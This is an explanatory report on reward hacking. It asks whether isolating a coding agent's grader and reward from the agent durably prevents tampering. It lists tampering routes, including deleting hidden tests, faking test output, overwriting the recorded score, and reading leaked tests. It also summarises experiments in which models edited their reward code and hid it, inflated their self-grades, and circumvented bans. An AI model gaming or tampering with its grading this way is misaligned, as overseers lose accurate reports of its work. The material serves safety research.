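# Whether Putting the Reward Mechanism Out of an AI Agent's Reach Is a Durable Safeguard

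## What is the reward mechanism, and what does keeping it out of reach mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent takes actions, and something outside it turns their outcome into a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make behavior that earned high rewards more likely. AI companies use this method to train large language models to write software, navigate websites and fill in spreadsheets. The trained agent may aim at the tasks its developers set or at the reward itself, and its work may look the same either way. One proposed safeguard is to keep whatever produces the reward out of the agent's reach, so that the agent has to do the task to get the reward.

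A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. Its developers might give it a software library, along with a user's complaint that the library's calendar function gives the wrong weekday for 29 February, and ask it to fix the bug. Once the agent has finished, another program, called the grader, runs a set of tests that the agent has never seen on the repaired library. Some of these tests failed before the repair and should now pass. Others already passed and should still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. For other tasks, the grader may be a person, or a second language model that marks the work against a list of criteria.

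Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and they describe this loop of task, attempt, score and adjustment as how reinforcement learning for language models now works. The agent tries to fix the same bug many times. Some widely used algorithms compare the attempts and strengthen whatever the agent did in the successful ones, so it learns nothing from a bug that it always fixes or never fixes. The interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of a training task is resistance to cheating, meaning that the agent can get a high reward only by solving the problem.

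An episode is the set of actions that share one reward. For the coding agent, it runs from opening the first file to handing in the repair. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), points out that an episode need not match one continuous transcript. If the developers then ask the same model to check its repair for mistakes, and score the check separately, the check is its own episode. Work from many transcripts can also share one reward, which makes the episode much longer.

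### The chain from action to reward

Between the agent's keystrokes and the change in the agent lie several steps, and each gives it a different opening.

| Link | In the bug-fixing example | How the agent could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent edits files and runs commands | This is the agent's own part, and any interference starts here |
| Result | The library as the agent leaves it | Leave a program running that acts while the grading goes on |
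| Observation | The files and test output that reach the grader | Make the library print a false "passed", or return objects that count as equal to anything |
| Grader | The hidden tests and the program that runs them | Delete a test, or rewrite the program |
| Recorded number | The 1 or 0, in a file or in memory | Overwrite it |
| Change to the model | The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Alter the training code |

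In this report, the reward mechanism means everything that turns an agent's behaviour into a reward. It includes the observations, the grader, the recorded number, and the people who write the tests, repair the grader and decide which results to trust. The update to the model comes just after the reward mechanism, but an agent that could reach the training code would have little need to tamper with the mechanism itself.

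The grader's observations are hard to put out of the agent's reach, because the grader has to look at something the agent made. *Truthgate* (2026), a paper on catching coding agents that cheat, notes that popular coding benchmarks run their tests on the repository (the project's folder of files) that the agent leaves behind. The recorded number can also exist in two copies, since a training system may write one to a log and use another to adjust the model. Mallen, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), observes that an agent that raised only the logged number would gain nothing in training, because the algorithm never reads it. "Reward" therefore has to mean the number used to adjust the model.

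An evaluation, in which developers or outsiders measure a finished model, follows the same chain except for the last link. The score goes into a table of results, and the model does not change. An agent may still try to get a high score.

In the standard textbook account of reinforcement learning, an agent cannot tamper with how its reward is calculated. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their introduction to the field, treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. They always include the reward calculation, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know exactly how the calculation works, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube and still fail to solve it.

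Sutton and Barto stipulate that the reward mechanism is out of the agent's reach, but an engineer has to build that separation, and it can fail. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described this difficulty early on in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), calling it "environmental embedding". Even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game needs a sensor or a set of transistors to compute it, and an agent that can act broadly enough in the world could in principle reach that hardware. They thought this failure was particularly hard to avoid, and worried most about cases where a person gives the reward, because the agent then has a reason to coerce or harm that person.

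### Reward-seeking and task-seeking agents

Now suppose someone has mistakenly given the coding agent write access to the hidden tests. The bug is hard to fix, but the agent could raise the reward to 1 by deleting one line from one test file. The calendar would still be wrong.

A reward-seeking agent does whatever it expects will be rewarded, whether or not the task gets done, so it deletes the line. A task-seeking agent tries to get the assigned task done even if this earns no reward, so it leaves the tests alone and keeps working on the calendar. The contrast follows a definition by the researcher Alex Turner, whose essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. Write access alone may not be enough to tell the two agents apart. If the bug can be fixed by swapping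 two characters, a reward-seeking agent may fix it too, because that is as easy as deleting the line.

These labels describe a model's choices. Mallen says explicitly that attributing a motivation to a model is a way of predicting its output from its input, and doesn't imply that the model contains anything like a desire. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use a compatible definition, in which a reward-seeking model forms a picture of its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes that grader rewards. It may seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as escaping modification. They warn that an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching.

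Researchers disagree about whether training produces reward-seeking agents at all. Turner argues that reward changes a model, but that the model need never make reward its goal. If the coding agent was working through leap-year rules when the reward arrived, training strengthens its habit of doing so. Training strengthens thoughts about the reward only if the agent already had them and they helped produce the behaviour. Turner concludes that reward will probably not be the main goal of agents trained this way, though some could come to care about it. Mallen replies that many different motivations, including reward-seeking, would score equally well in training, and that reward-seeking has the advantage of being one simple aim that fits every task. An agent with a set of narrower habits has to acquire a new one whenever the tasks change.

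### Gaming and tampering

Reward hacking means getting reward in a way the designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues used the term for a wide range of cases. In one of their examples, a fictional cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts its eyes. In another, an agent exploits a memory error in its reward program to give itself an enormous score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a flaw in the grader's criteria but leaves the mechanism as it is, and reward tampering, which interferes with the mechanism.

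The coding agent can do either. If the complaint mentions three dates, the agent might guess that the tests use the same three and write a special case that returns the right weekday for each, leaving the faulty calculation in place. If the guess is right, the tests pass even though the library is still broken, which is gaming. Deleting the tests or replacing the recorded 0 with a 1 would be tampering.

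Notation adapted from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the difference exact. The reward is r = R(o; θ), where o is what the grader observes and θ is everything that determines how it scores, such as the test files and the code that runs them. The symbol θ* denotes the version of θ that would reward exactly what the developers intended.

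- An agent that games the reward leaves θ alone and lets o report its work correctly. It looks for work on which R(o; θ) is high although R(o; θ*) is low.
- An agent that tampers changes θ, overwrites r, or falsifies o.

Everitt and colleagues treat changes to the reward function and falsified inputs as separate problems with separate solutions, and they leave gaming out of their analysis. Some cases fall near the line between gaming and tampering. For example, a repair that makes every comparison in a program come out true leaves the tests unchanged, but they no longer measure anything. This report counts that as tampering because the grader receives false input. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* instead classifies it as "task gaming", which covers any cheating on a task that someone has stated to the model, and distinguishes it from exploiting a flawed reward during training.

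Reward hacking also differs from reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned the narrow habit of marking difficult tests "skip". This model hacks its reward without any representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave impeccably as long as good behaviour is what gets rewarded.

Gaming and tampering call for different remedies. More accurate grading, such as tests for every date in a century, works against gaming. Leike and colleagues wrote that tampering may call instead for stronger software and hardware around the grader and, if the grader is a learned model, for protecting the human feedback that trains it. A barrier is meant to stop tampering and does not improve a badly chosen test. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined six common isolation measures for testing AI agents. Running the grader in a separate environment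 removed most of the openings the paper classed as structural, but none of the six measures affected whether the success criterion captured the task.

### Barriers and degrees of reach

A barrier is the set of physical and procedural measures that keep the reward mechanism out of the agent's reach. Physical measures limit what the agent's actions can affect. For example, the grader may run on a separate machine, there may be no network connection to it, or the operating system may block the agent's account from writing to the test files. Procedural measures determine who may change the grader, who has to approve the change, and whether grading starts only after the agent has stopped. Most real barriers combine both kinds. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, the agent's code runs under an account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs,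 and the grader shuts down the agent's processes before it computes the reward.

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about, meaning a reason to do it as a means to reward, when the agent can cause it and it would raise the reward the agent observes. A barrier removes the agent's ability to tamper with the reward mechanism, but tampering would still raise the observed reward if the agent could manage it.

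An agent's reach comes in degrees, and the mildest is being able to read. An agent that sees the hidden tests or a copy of the answer hasn't changed anything, but it knows which inputs to special-case. Hiding the tests therefore also makes gaming harder, although the main purpose of the barrier is to stop tampering. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* examined test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found that some models had looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. On one standard bug-fixing benchmark, at least 0.1 percent of the logs contained a successful solution obtained this way.

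The next method is to feed the grader false inputs, as when the repaired library prints a fake test report. The agent needs no access to the grader for this, as long as the grader accepts its inputs as true. Altering the grader or the recorded number requires more access. In 2018 Leike and colleagues could cite few examples of such tampering beyond a version of Super Mario in which certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, write in a higher score. They called such examples somewhat contrived, and thought that careful software design might determine whether tampering became a real problem.

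Influence over people is the hardest kind of reach to define. The coding agent might write in its repair notes that one of the hidden tests must be faulty and that somebody should remove it. Sometimes that will be true and useful. File permissions can't separate honest reports from manipulative ones, and engineers who refused to read anything the agent wrote would lose much of the benefit of having it.

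Blocking one kind of access does not necessarily block another. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave a scripted attacker tasks in which an agent trains a small model and reports how well the model performs. The attacker tried both to rewrite the scoring code and to read the held-out test data. When they locked the scoring code, every attempt to rewrite it failed and every attempt to read the data succeeded. When they blocked access to the data instead, the results reversed. Only the two defences together stopped both attacks, and they did so in all 120 runs with each of two language models. The researchers did not test attempts to break out through the operating system.

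An agent always has some reach into the reward mechanism, because it has to submit something for grading. A coding agent submits a program, which the grader then runs.

### The question

If a barrier keeps a coding agent away from its reward mechanism, and its tests pass only when the bug is gone, a task-seeking agent will fix the bug because that is the task, and a reward-seeking agent will fix it because it has no other way to get the reward, at least under conditions that need spelling out. One view is that developers cannot rely on this similarity for long, because the mechanism always sits somewhere in the physical world, more capable agents will find more ways to reach it, and an agent that behaved well for lack of an alternative will stop once it has one. On this view, developers should work on what agents aim at instead. The other view is that a barrier only has to make tampering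 difficult enough, for agents of a given ability, while people depend on their work. Those who lean this way can add that reward-seeking agents may be a comparatively manageable kind of misaligned AI. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen calls them and their near relatives notably safer in many ways than an AI that plots to gain control of the world's resources, partly because separate copies generally share no common goal, but still considers them a substantial concern.

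## When do reward-seeking and task-seeking agents behave the same?

Two agents with different aims act alike as long as the same actions serve both aims best. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of two coding agents, one seeking the logged reward and the other seeking the reward that adjusts the model. Both write code that passes the tests when that is their best option, and they behave differently only when one of them gains a shortcut.

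The same goes for the agent repairing the calendar function. Wanting a working calendar and wanting a reward of 1 both lead to an honest repair under three conditions:

1. The grader agrees with the task on every outcome the agent can bring about, so that the reward is high when the bug is gone and low when it isn't.
2. The agent sees no way of tampering that is worth trying.
3. The agent expects a grader to score its work.

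If the first condition fails, a reward-seeking agent games the tests. If the second fails, it tampers with them. If the third fails, it has no reward to work for, so its aim gives it no reason to fix the calendar. A barrier mainly helps with the second condition.

### A grader that agrees with the task

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out how demanding the first condition is. They compare the reward the designers intend with the proxy, which is the reward the agent gets. For a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, J*(π) is the average intended reward and J(π) is the average proxy reward. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ with J*(π) > J*(π′) but J(π) < J(π′), so that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the intended reward.

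Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the opposite. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot and the owner never have opposite preferences between two sets of rooms. But they can if the robot is able to act at random. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and earns a reward of 1. Cleaning the attic and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom is worth 1.5 on average and earns an average reward of 1.5, so the robot prefers this option and the owner prefers the other.

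Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including random ones, a proxy can avoid conflicting with the intended reward only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This remains true when only policies close to the maximum reward are considered. They also claimed that an imperfect proxy without conflicts always exists for a finite list of policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition on how varied the policies are. With just two policies, for example, a proxy that scores them differently must either agree completely with the intended reward or contradict it.

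This standard is very strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking. The two kinds of agent will behave alike on a task if the policies that earn the most reward are exactly those that complete it. A grader that gives partial marks could misrank dozens of bad repairs and still reserve full marks for correct ones. But this only helps if the agent can find a correct repair. An agent that can't will settle for whichever bad repair scores best, so the misranking affects which one it chooses.

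The grader can also reject good work. If one hidden test has the wrong weekday for 29 February, the task-seeking agent fixes the calendar and scores 0, while the reward-seeking agent adds a special case for that date if it can guess the weekday in the test.

### When tampering is worth trying

Suppose now that the grader is accurate, and that the agent has to choose between honest work and tampering. Honest work earns a reward of 1 with probability s and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is s. Tampering earns 1 with probability q, and if it fails the agent loses k. Its expected reward is q − (1 − q)k. A reward-seeking agent tampers when this is more than s, which rearranges to

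q > (s + k) / (1 + k).

With s = 0.7 and k = 1, the threshold is 1.7/2, or 0.85. The reward-seeking agent leaves the tests alone unless it thinks tampering has more than an 85 percent chance of working. If the task is impossible, s is 0 and the threshold falls to 0.5. If there is also no penalty, any chance above zero is enough for it to tamper. The task-seeking agent gains nothing from tampering, whatever the value of q, because the calendar would still be wrong.

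The table gives the threshold for some other values.

| Chance that honest work succeeds (s) | No penalty (k = 0) | k = 1 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0 (impossible task) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Whether a barrier is good enough therefore depends on the tasks and the penalties as well as on its security. An agent that estimates it has a 30 percent chance of getting past the barrier will work honestly on a task with s = 0.7, even if there is no penalty for failed tampering. On an impossible task, it will tamper unless the penalty k is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. Developers can thus make the same barrier effective in more cases by removing impossible tasks or penalising failed tampering.

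If a failed attempt at tampering scores 0, like a failed repair, then k is 0 and the agent tampers whenever that looks more likely to work than honest effort. Developers can penalize only the attempts they notice. If they notice one failed attempt in five, a penalty of 1 averages 0.2 per failed attempt, and the threshold for s = 0.7 drops from 0.85 to 0.75. Mallen of Redwood Research points out that an agent interested only in the reward for the current episode might not care much about getting caught, because it might not care what happens after it has rewarded itself. Retraining such an agent after the episode would add nothing to k.

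The agent may also be able to repair the calendar and tamper with the tests as insurance. Suppose a failed attempt at tampering reduces the reward by k but the honest work still counts. Adding the attempt then raises the expected reward when q > k / (1 − s + k). For s = 0.7 and k = 1, this threshold is about 0.77 instead of 0.85. Without a penalty, the threshold is zero for any task the agent might fail, so an easy task is no longer enough to protect the tests.

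The value of s can change during an episode. An agent that starts with s = 0.7 and then watches several repairs fail might revise it to 0.1, which lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.55 when k = 1. If it puts q at 0.6, it works honestly at first and tampers after the revision.

Some experiments are consistent with this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzle games that contained a hidden solution and an exploitable bug, and gradually made the games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models and games, cheating became more frequent as the difficulty rose.

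A falling s predicts this, but a model could behave the same way without calculating anything. *Breaking Bad* (2026) used stories about everyday tasks, with no cheating in them, to identify a pattern of internal activity that represents a task going badly. In one model, Qwen3.6-27B, this signal rose gradually over the ten turns before a cheat, and artificially strengthening or weakening it changed how often the model cheated. The signal might be the model's version of a low s, or it might work more like frustration. In another model, GPT-OSS, the signal was present in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat, so a low estimate of success can't fully explain that model's cheating.

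### The agent's estimate, not the actual barrier

The q in the formula is the agent's own estimate of the chance that tampering would succeed. If the tests are on a machine that nothing can reach, the true chance is zero, but an agent that believes it is 0.9 will still try. If the barrier has a hole that the agent doesn't know about, the agent will behave well until it learns of the hole. Its good behaviour up to then is evidence of what it believed, but only weak evidence of how secure the barrier was.

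*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains how an agent's choices can reveal such beliefs. An optimal agent choosing between two medical treatments switches from one to the other where their expected benefits are equal, so an observer who knows what the agent values can infer its estimates from the switching point. Likewise, if a reward-seeking agent tampers when s = 0.7 and k = 1, it must have put q above 0.85. We learn less from an agent that doesn't tamper, because it may be reward-seeking with a low q or task-seeking with any q.

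Developers could try to lower q by telling the agent that the barrier is sound, but this works only if the agent believes them. Mallen thinks it highly plausible that an AI would distrust its developers even when they describe an experiment honestly. The agent's estimate can also vary from run to run. If a model does ten thousand tasks and badly underestimates the barrier in ten of them, it can try to breach the barrier in those ten even though its average estimate of q is well below the threshold.

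### How a diagram reveals an incentive to tamper

The threshold describes a single choice. For tasks with many steps, Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to work out whether an agent could ever gain by tampering. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that matters, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

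Their running example is a small grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area, so the reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The agent's first action A₁ affects the grid's next state S₂, which determines the reward R₂. The diagram therefore contains the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, and the agent can raise its reward only by moving objects.

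In the second version, the reward function itself is on the grid. The observed reward is now

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each θ is either 1 or −1, and the agent flips it by stepping on its tile. Stepping on another tile, which represents the user, sets θ_diamond to 1 and θ_rock to −1, the values the designers intend. The initial values are wrong and reward rocks instead of diamonds, so the agent should visit the user and then collect diamonds.

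An agent that maximises observed reward does better by setting the reward values of diamonds and rocks to 1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 at each step, although the intended reward is 0. If it left the values alone and collected only the diamond, it would observe a reward of 1 at each step.

The diagram shows this possibility without anyone having to work out the best plan:

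1. Find the circle for whatever the agent might tamper with. Here it is θ₂, the values of the reward function after the first action.
2. Follow the arrows forward from the agent's decisions, looking for a path that passes through this circle and ends at a reward. There is one, A₁ → θ₂ → R₂.
3. If there were no such path, changing θ₂ could not be a means to reward. Since there is one, the agent may have an instrumental goal to change it.

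Step 3 uses "may" because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. If the reward function already gave the maximum everywhere, the path would still exist, but the agent would gain nothing by tampering. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. Similarly, in the threshold formula, if honest work is certain to succeed, s is 1 and no value of q is high enough for the agent to gain by tampering.

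In a third version, the agent can create false inputs. The agent and the reward function see only four tiles near the agent, and the agent can cover this view with fake diamonds, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Its actions can now affect the reward by changing how the grid produces observations. To get the highest reward, the agent covers all four tiles with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

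The arrows describe what actions can do in the environment, whether or not the agent is clever enough to find them. Suppose the operating system stops the coding agent from writing to the hidden tests, but an undiscovered flaw lets some long sequence of commands get around this. The arrow from the agent's actions to the tests remains, and changing the tests would still raise the reward. An agent that can't find the sequence has the incentive but lacks the capability, and a more capable agent might find it. Only a barrier that no sequence of actions could get past would remove the arrow. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, and warn that incentives which cause no tampering in current systems may cause it in more capable ones. Like Everitt and colleagues, they look for training designs that remove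 the incentive itself.

A diagram's accuracy also depends on what its author knows. *Agent Incentives* (2021) compares two diagrams of the same situation and finds that only the one showing the full causal structure represents the incentives correctly. An engineer who doesn't know about the flaw in the operating system would leave out the arrow and wrongly conclude that the agent has no incentive to touch the tests.

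### Where a trained model may not fit

Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimises its reward. They therefore start from a reward-seeking agent and leave open whether training produces one. Their standard agent considers every possible policy, predicts the total reward of each and chooses the best. They also assume separate time steps, clearly defined actions and observations, a single fixed task, and an agent that keeps learning while it is in use, whereas developers usually train a language model before deploying it. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to training in separate phases, but leave the details to later work.

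A theorem by Richens and Everitt, presented in *Math for AI safety*, gives some reason to think that very capable agents would come closer to this ideal. It concerns agents that keep choosing nearly optimally whenever some part of their environment changes. Under certain technical conditions, the behaviour of such an agent determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the utility is the observed reward, the model includes the grader and the recorded number. An agent this good at getting reward in changing circumstances would have to behave as if it knew how the reward mechanism works.

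Training can also stop well short of the optimum. Uesato and colleagues distinguish between the behaviour that a learning algorithm would eventually converge to and the direction of each update. An update can strengthen only what the agent has tried. Mallen thinks many current models finish training without certain reward hacks because they never stumbled on them. A model might also get caught a few times early, give up a hack, and never discover that a subtler version would have earned reward. It would then not tamper with the tests even if q were above the threshold. Its developers would see what looks like a task-seeking agent, or like proof that the barrier works.

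*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested small trained agents in a grid world where they had to fetch a key and open a door, but could also take an action that tampered with their reward. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. They tampered more often than an agent choosing actions at random in some settings, and less often in others. The paper concludes that the agents mostly failed to learn the task, and warns against saying that they learned to tamper.

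Language models don't follow the threshold neatly either. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five of them 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. The instructions said that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed, so an honest solution could not be accepted. Adding a special case for the faulty test would almost certainly work. This is gaming, but the same arithmetic applies, so a reward-seeking agent should cheat nearly every time. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of episodes, Qwen in 69 percent and DeepSeek in 65 percent, while two Claude models never did. A notice that a human auditor would review every file change should have raised k, but it had no statistically reliable effect. The review would come after the task, so an agent that cared only about the current episode could have ignored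 it.

Ozer and Nti later ran two more models, which cheated in 69 and 100 percent of episodes. They then gave all seven models the same tasks with one added sentence, which said that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it. None cheated in any of the 280 episodes, although five had cheated before. The added sentence left the tests unchanged, but it may have changed what the models expected to count as success. A reward-seeking agent might now expect a reward for following the specification. A task-seeking agent that had thought its task was to pass the tests would also stop cheating, so the result doesn't show which kind of agent these models resemble.

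Mallen, writing for Redwood Research in May 2026, said that current models' misaligned behaviour was still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembled that of an AI focused on doing well in training and evaluations. If that trend continues, the threshold will predict the behaviour of later models better than that of current ones.

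## What do AI models do when the reward mechanism is within reach?

Without a barrier, the agent's estimate of its chance of tampering successfully (q) rises towards 1, so a reward-seeking agent should tamper on nearly any task it might fail. Researchers have tested versions of this situation by giving models access to their reward code, their own grades or the hidden tests. If a model behaves just as well with access as without it, its good behaviour doesn't depend on the barrier.

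### Turner's objection and what would test it

Turner's objection that reward only strengthens the thinking that led to it gives a reason to expect good behaviour to continue if the barrier fails. A coding agent behind a barrier that works has never earned a reward by changing tests, so it has no habit of changing them. If it gained write access to the tests, it would most likely carry on with its assigned task, even if it knew that deleting a test would raise the reward.

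Cases where habit and reward would lead to different behaviour are better evidence on whether Turner is right than counts of how often models tamper. Counts can't settle the question, because a narrow habit can lead to tampering and a reward-seeking agent may hold back if it suspects a trap. A reward-seeking agent should take up a kind of tampering that training never rewarded, once it sees that doing so would increase its reward. It should also change its behaviour when its beliefs about what the grader rewards change. An agent acting on habit has no particular reason to do either.

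METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though they showed awareness that users wouldn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models cheat because they misunderstand the task. But a model could also keep a strong habit while knowing it is unwelcome, so the finding doesn't answer Turner's objection.

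### Editing the reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was the first experiment to show a language model progressing from mild cheating to reward tampering. The researchers trained a model in a series of environments that each offered a way to cheat. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave the model a version of its own code in which it could edit the part that calculated its reward. They never trained the model in this last environment, so it had never been rewarded for such an edit.

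The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in seven of those it also took steps to hide the edit. A comparison model that had not been trained in any of the cheating environments never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials. Adding standard harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model not to be sycophantic reduced the rate a lot, but not to zero.

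So a model can start tampering in a way that its training never rewarded. This is some evidence of reward-seeking, but a model that has learned to alter one file recording its performance might also alter another out of habit, without any thought of reward. Anthropic also made it easier than normal for the model to arrive at tampering by deliberately rewarding dishonesty, explaining to it that it was in training, and giving it a private scratchpad for planning. Even then, the model left its reward alone in 99.86 percent of trials.

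*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a later paper, found a similar effect using 8,993 tasks whose instructions stated how the reward would be calculated. After models were trained on examples of cheating that did little harm, they cheated successfully much more often on tasks where cheating did serious harm.

### Models that grade themselves

In Anthropic's experiment, the model had to find a way to reach the reward mechanism. Africa and Ting (2026) removed that step in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* by letting models set their own reward. "Wireheading" is an older word for taking control of one's own reward. It comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively.

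Africa and Ting first prove that an ideal reward-maximising agent would do the same under certain conditions. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that tampering always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. If the agent can tamper at every step, then tampering now earns at least 1 − r more on average than working honestly now. Honest work can't make up this difference later, because an agent that tampers now can still earn the maximum reward at every later step.

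They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In the first of three conditions, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

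The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. However, much of the inflation occurred without any incentive. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the models with control over their reward inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75 percent of the sums right.

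These results fit Turner's account. The training algorithm strengthens whatever precedes a high reward, which here was writing down a high grade, so a model with no aims would have drifted the same way. The experiment does show a second reason for a barrier during training. An exposed reward mechanism makes the model's score meaningless, and it also changes what the model learns. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist inflating their grades, or might do it more subtly.

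### Reading the hidden tests

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested much stronger models on work closer to what coding agents do in practice. They took 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of programming and system administration, and added an "admin" folder to the agent's file system, as if someone had leaked it. Its contents included the hidden tests for the task. A monitoring program recorded every time the agent opened one of these files, so the researchers didn't need a person or a second model to spot cheating.

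Roth and colleagues ran each model with several versions of the instructions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model read the hidden tests under three of those versions, calculated from the counts they report.

| Model | No added instruction | Told to avoid a possible vulnerability | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 25 | 5 |
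| Kimi K3 | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 55 | 16 |

The first column may overstate the amount of cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid opening them, and an agent that explores its surroundings will open files. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the task without them.

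In the last column, the folder was just as accessible as before, yet one sentence stopped three of the five models from reading the tests at all. For those three, in this one situation, an instruction was as effective as a barrier. But developers can only forbid access to a place they know about. The general warning in the middle column is closer to their usual situation, and it cut the rate by roughly half for four models, while Gemini's rate went up. GLM-5.2 also found a gap in the explicit ban. In one run, it reasoned that being told not to read the files didn't rule out running them.

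A model that reads the tests may still refuse to change them, so the experiment gives no direct estimate of how often these models would tamper.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Counts like these can't show whether a model is acting out of habit or seeking reward. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, came closer to distinguishing the two by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards while keeping its access the same.

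In one of their examples, they asked a model from late in a training run to produce a random odd number. The prompt also contained a block of data, apparently left there by accident, which revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

The researchers trained models on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that treated a certain claim about the grader as true. The models then carried that belief into tasks whose prompts didn't mention it. Putting the claim in the prompt wouldn't be a reliable test, because a capable model may suspect that it is false.

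Suppose the documents imply that graders reward list comprehensions over for-loops in Python. Both can build a list, but a comprehension does it in one line and a loop takes several. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like them, or the training may just have made them more likely to come up. To separate these explanations, the researchers set the grader's preference against another authority's. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, and a second copy on documents that say the reverse. In other versions, the opposing authority was the user or, as a control that should have little influence, a fictional EU regulation.

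They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated the grader gap:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature such as using comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G_f means the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means the other authority prefers ¬f. Each rate is how often that copy's code shows f rather than ¬f. For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points. A model that uses comprehensions 70 percent of the time in both copies, regardless of what either authority prefers, has a gap of zero. The gap is 100 for a model that always follows the grader's preference and −100 for one that always follows the other authority's.

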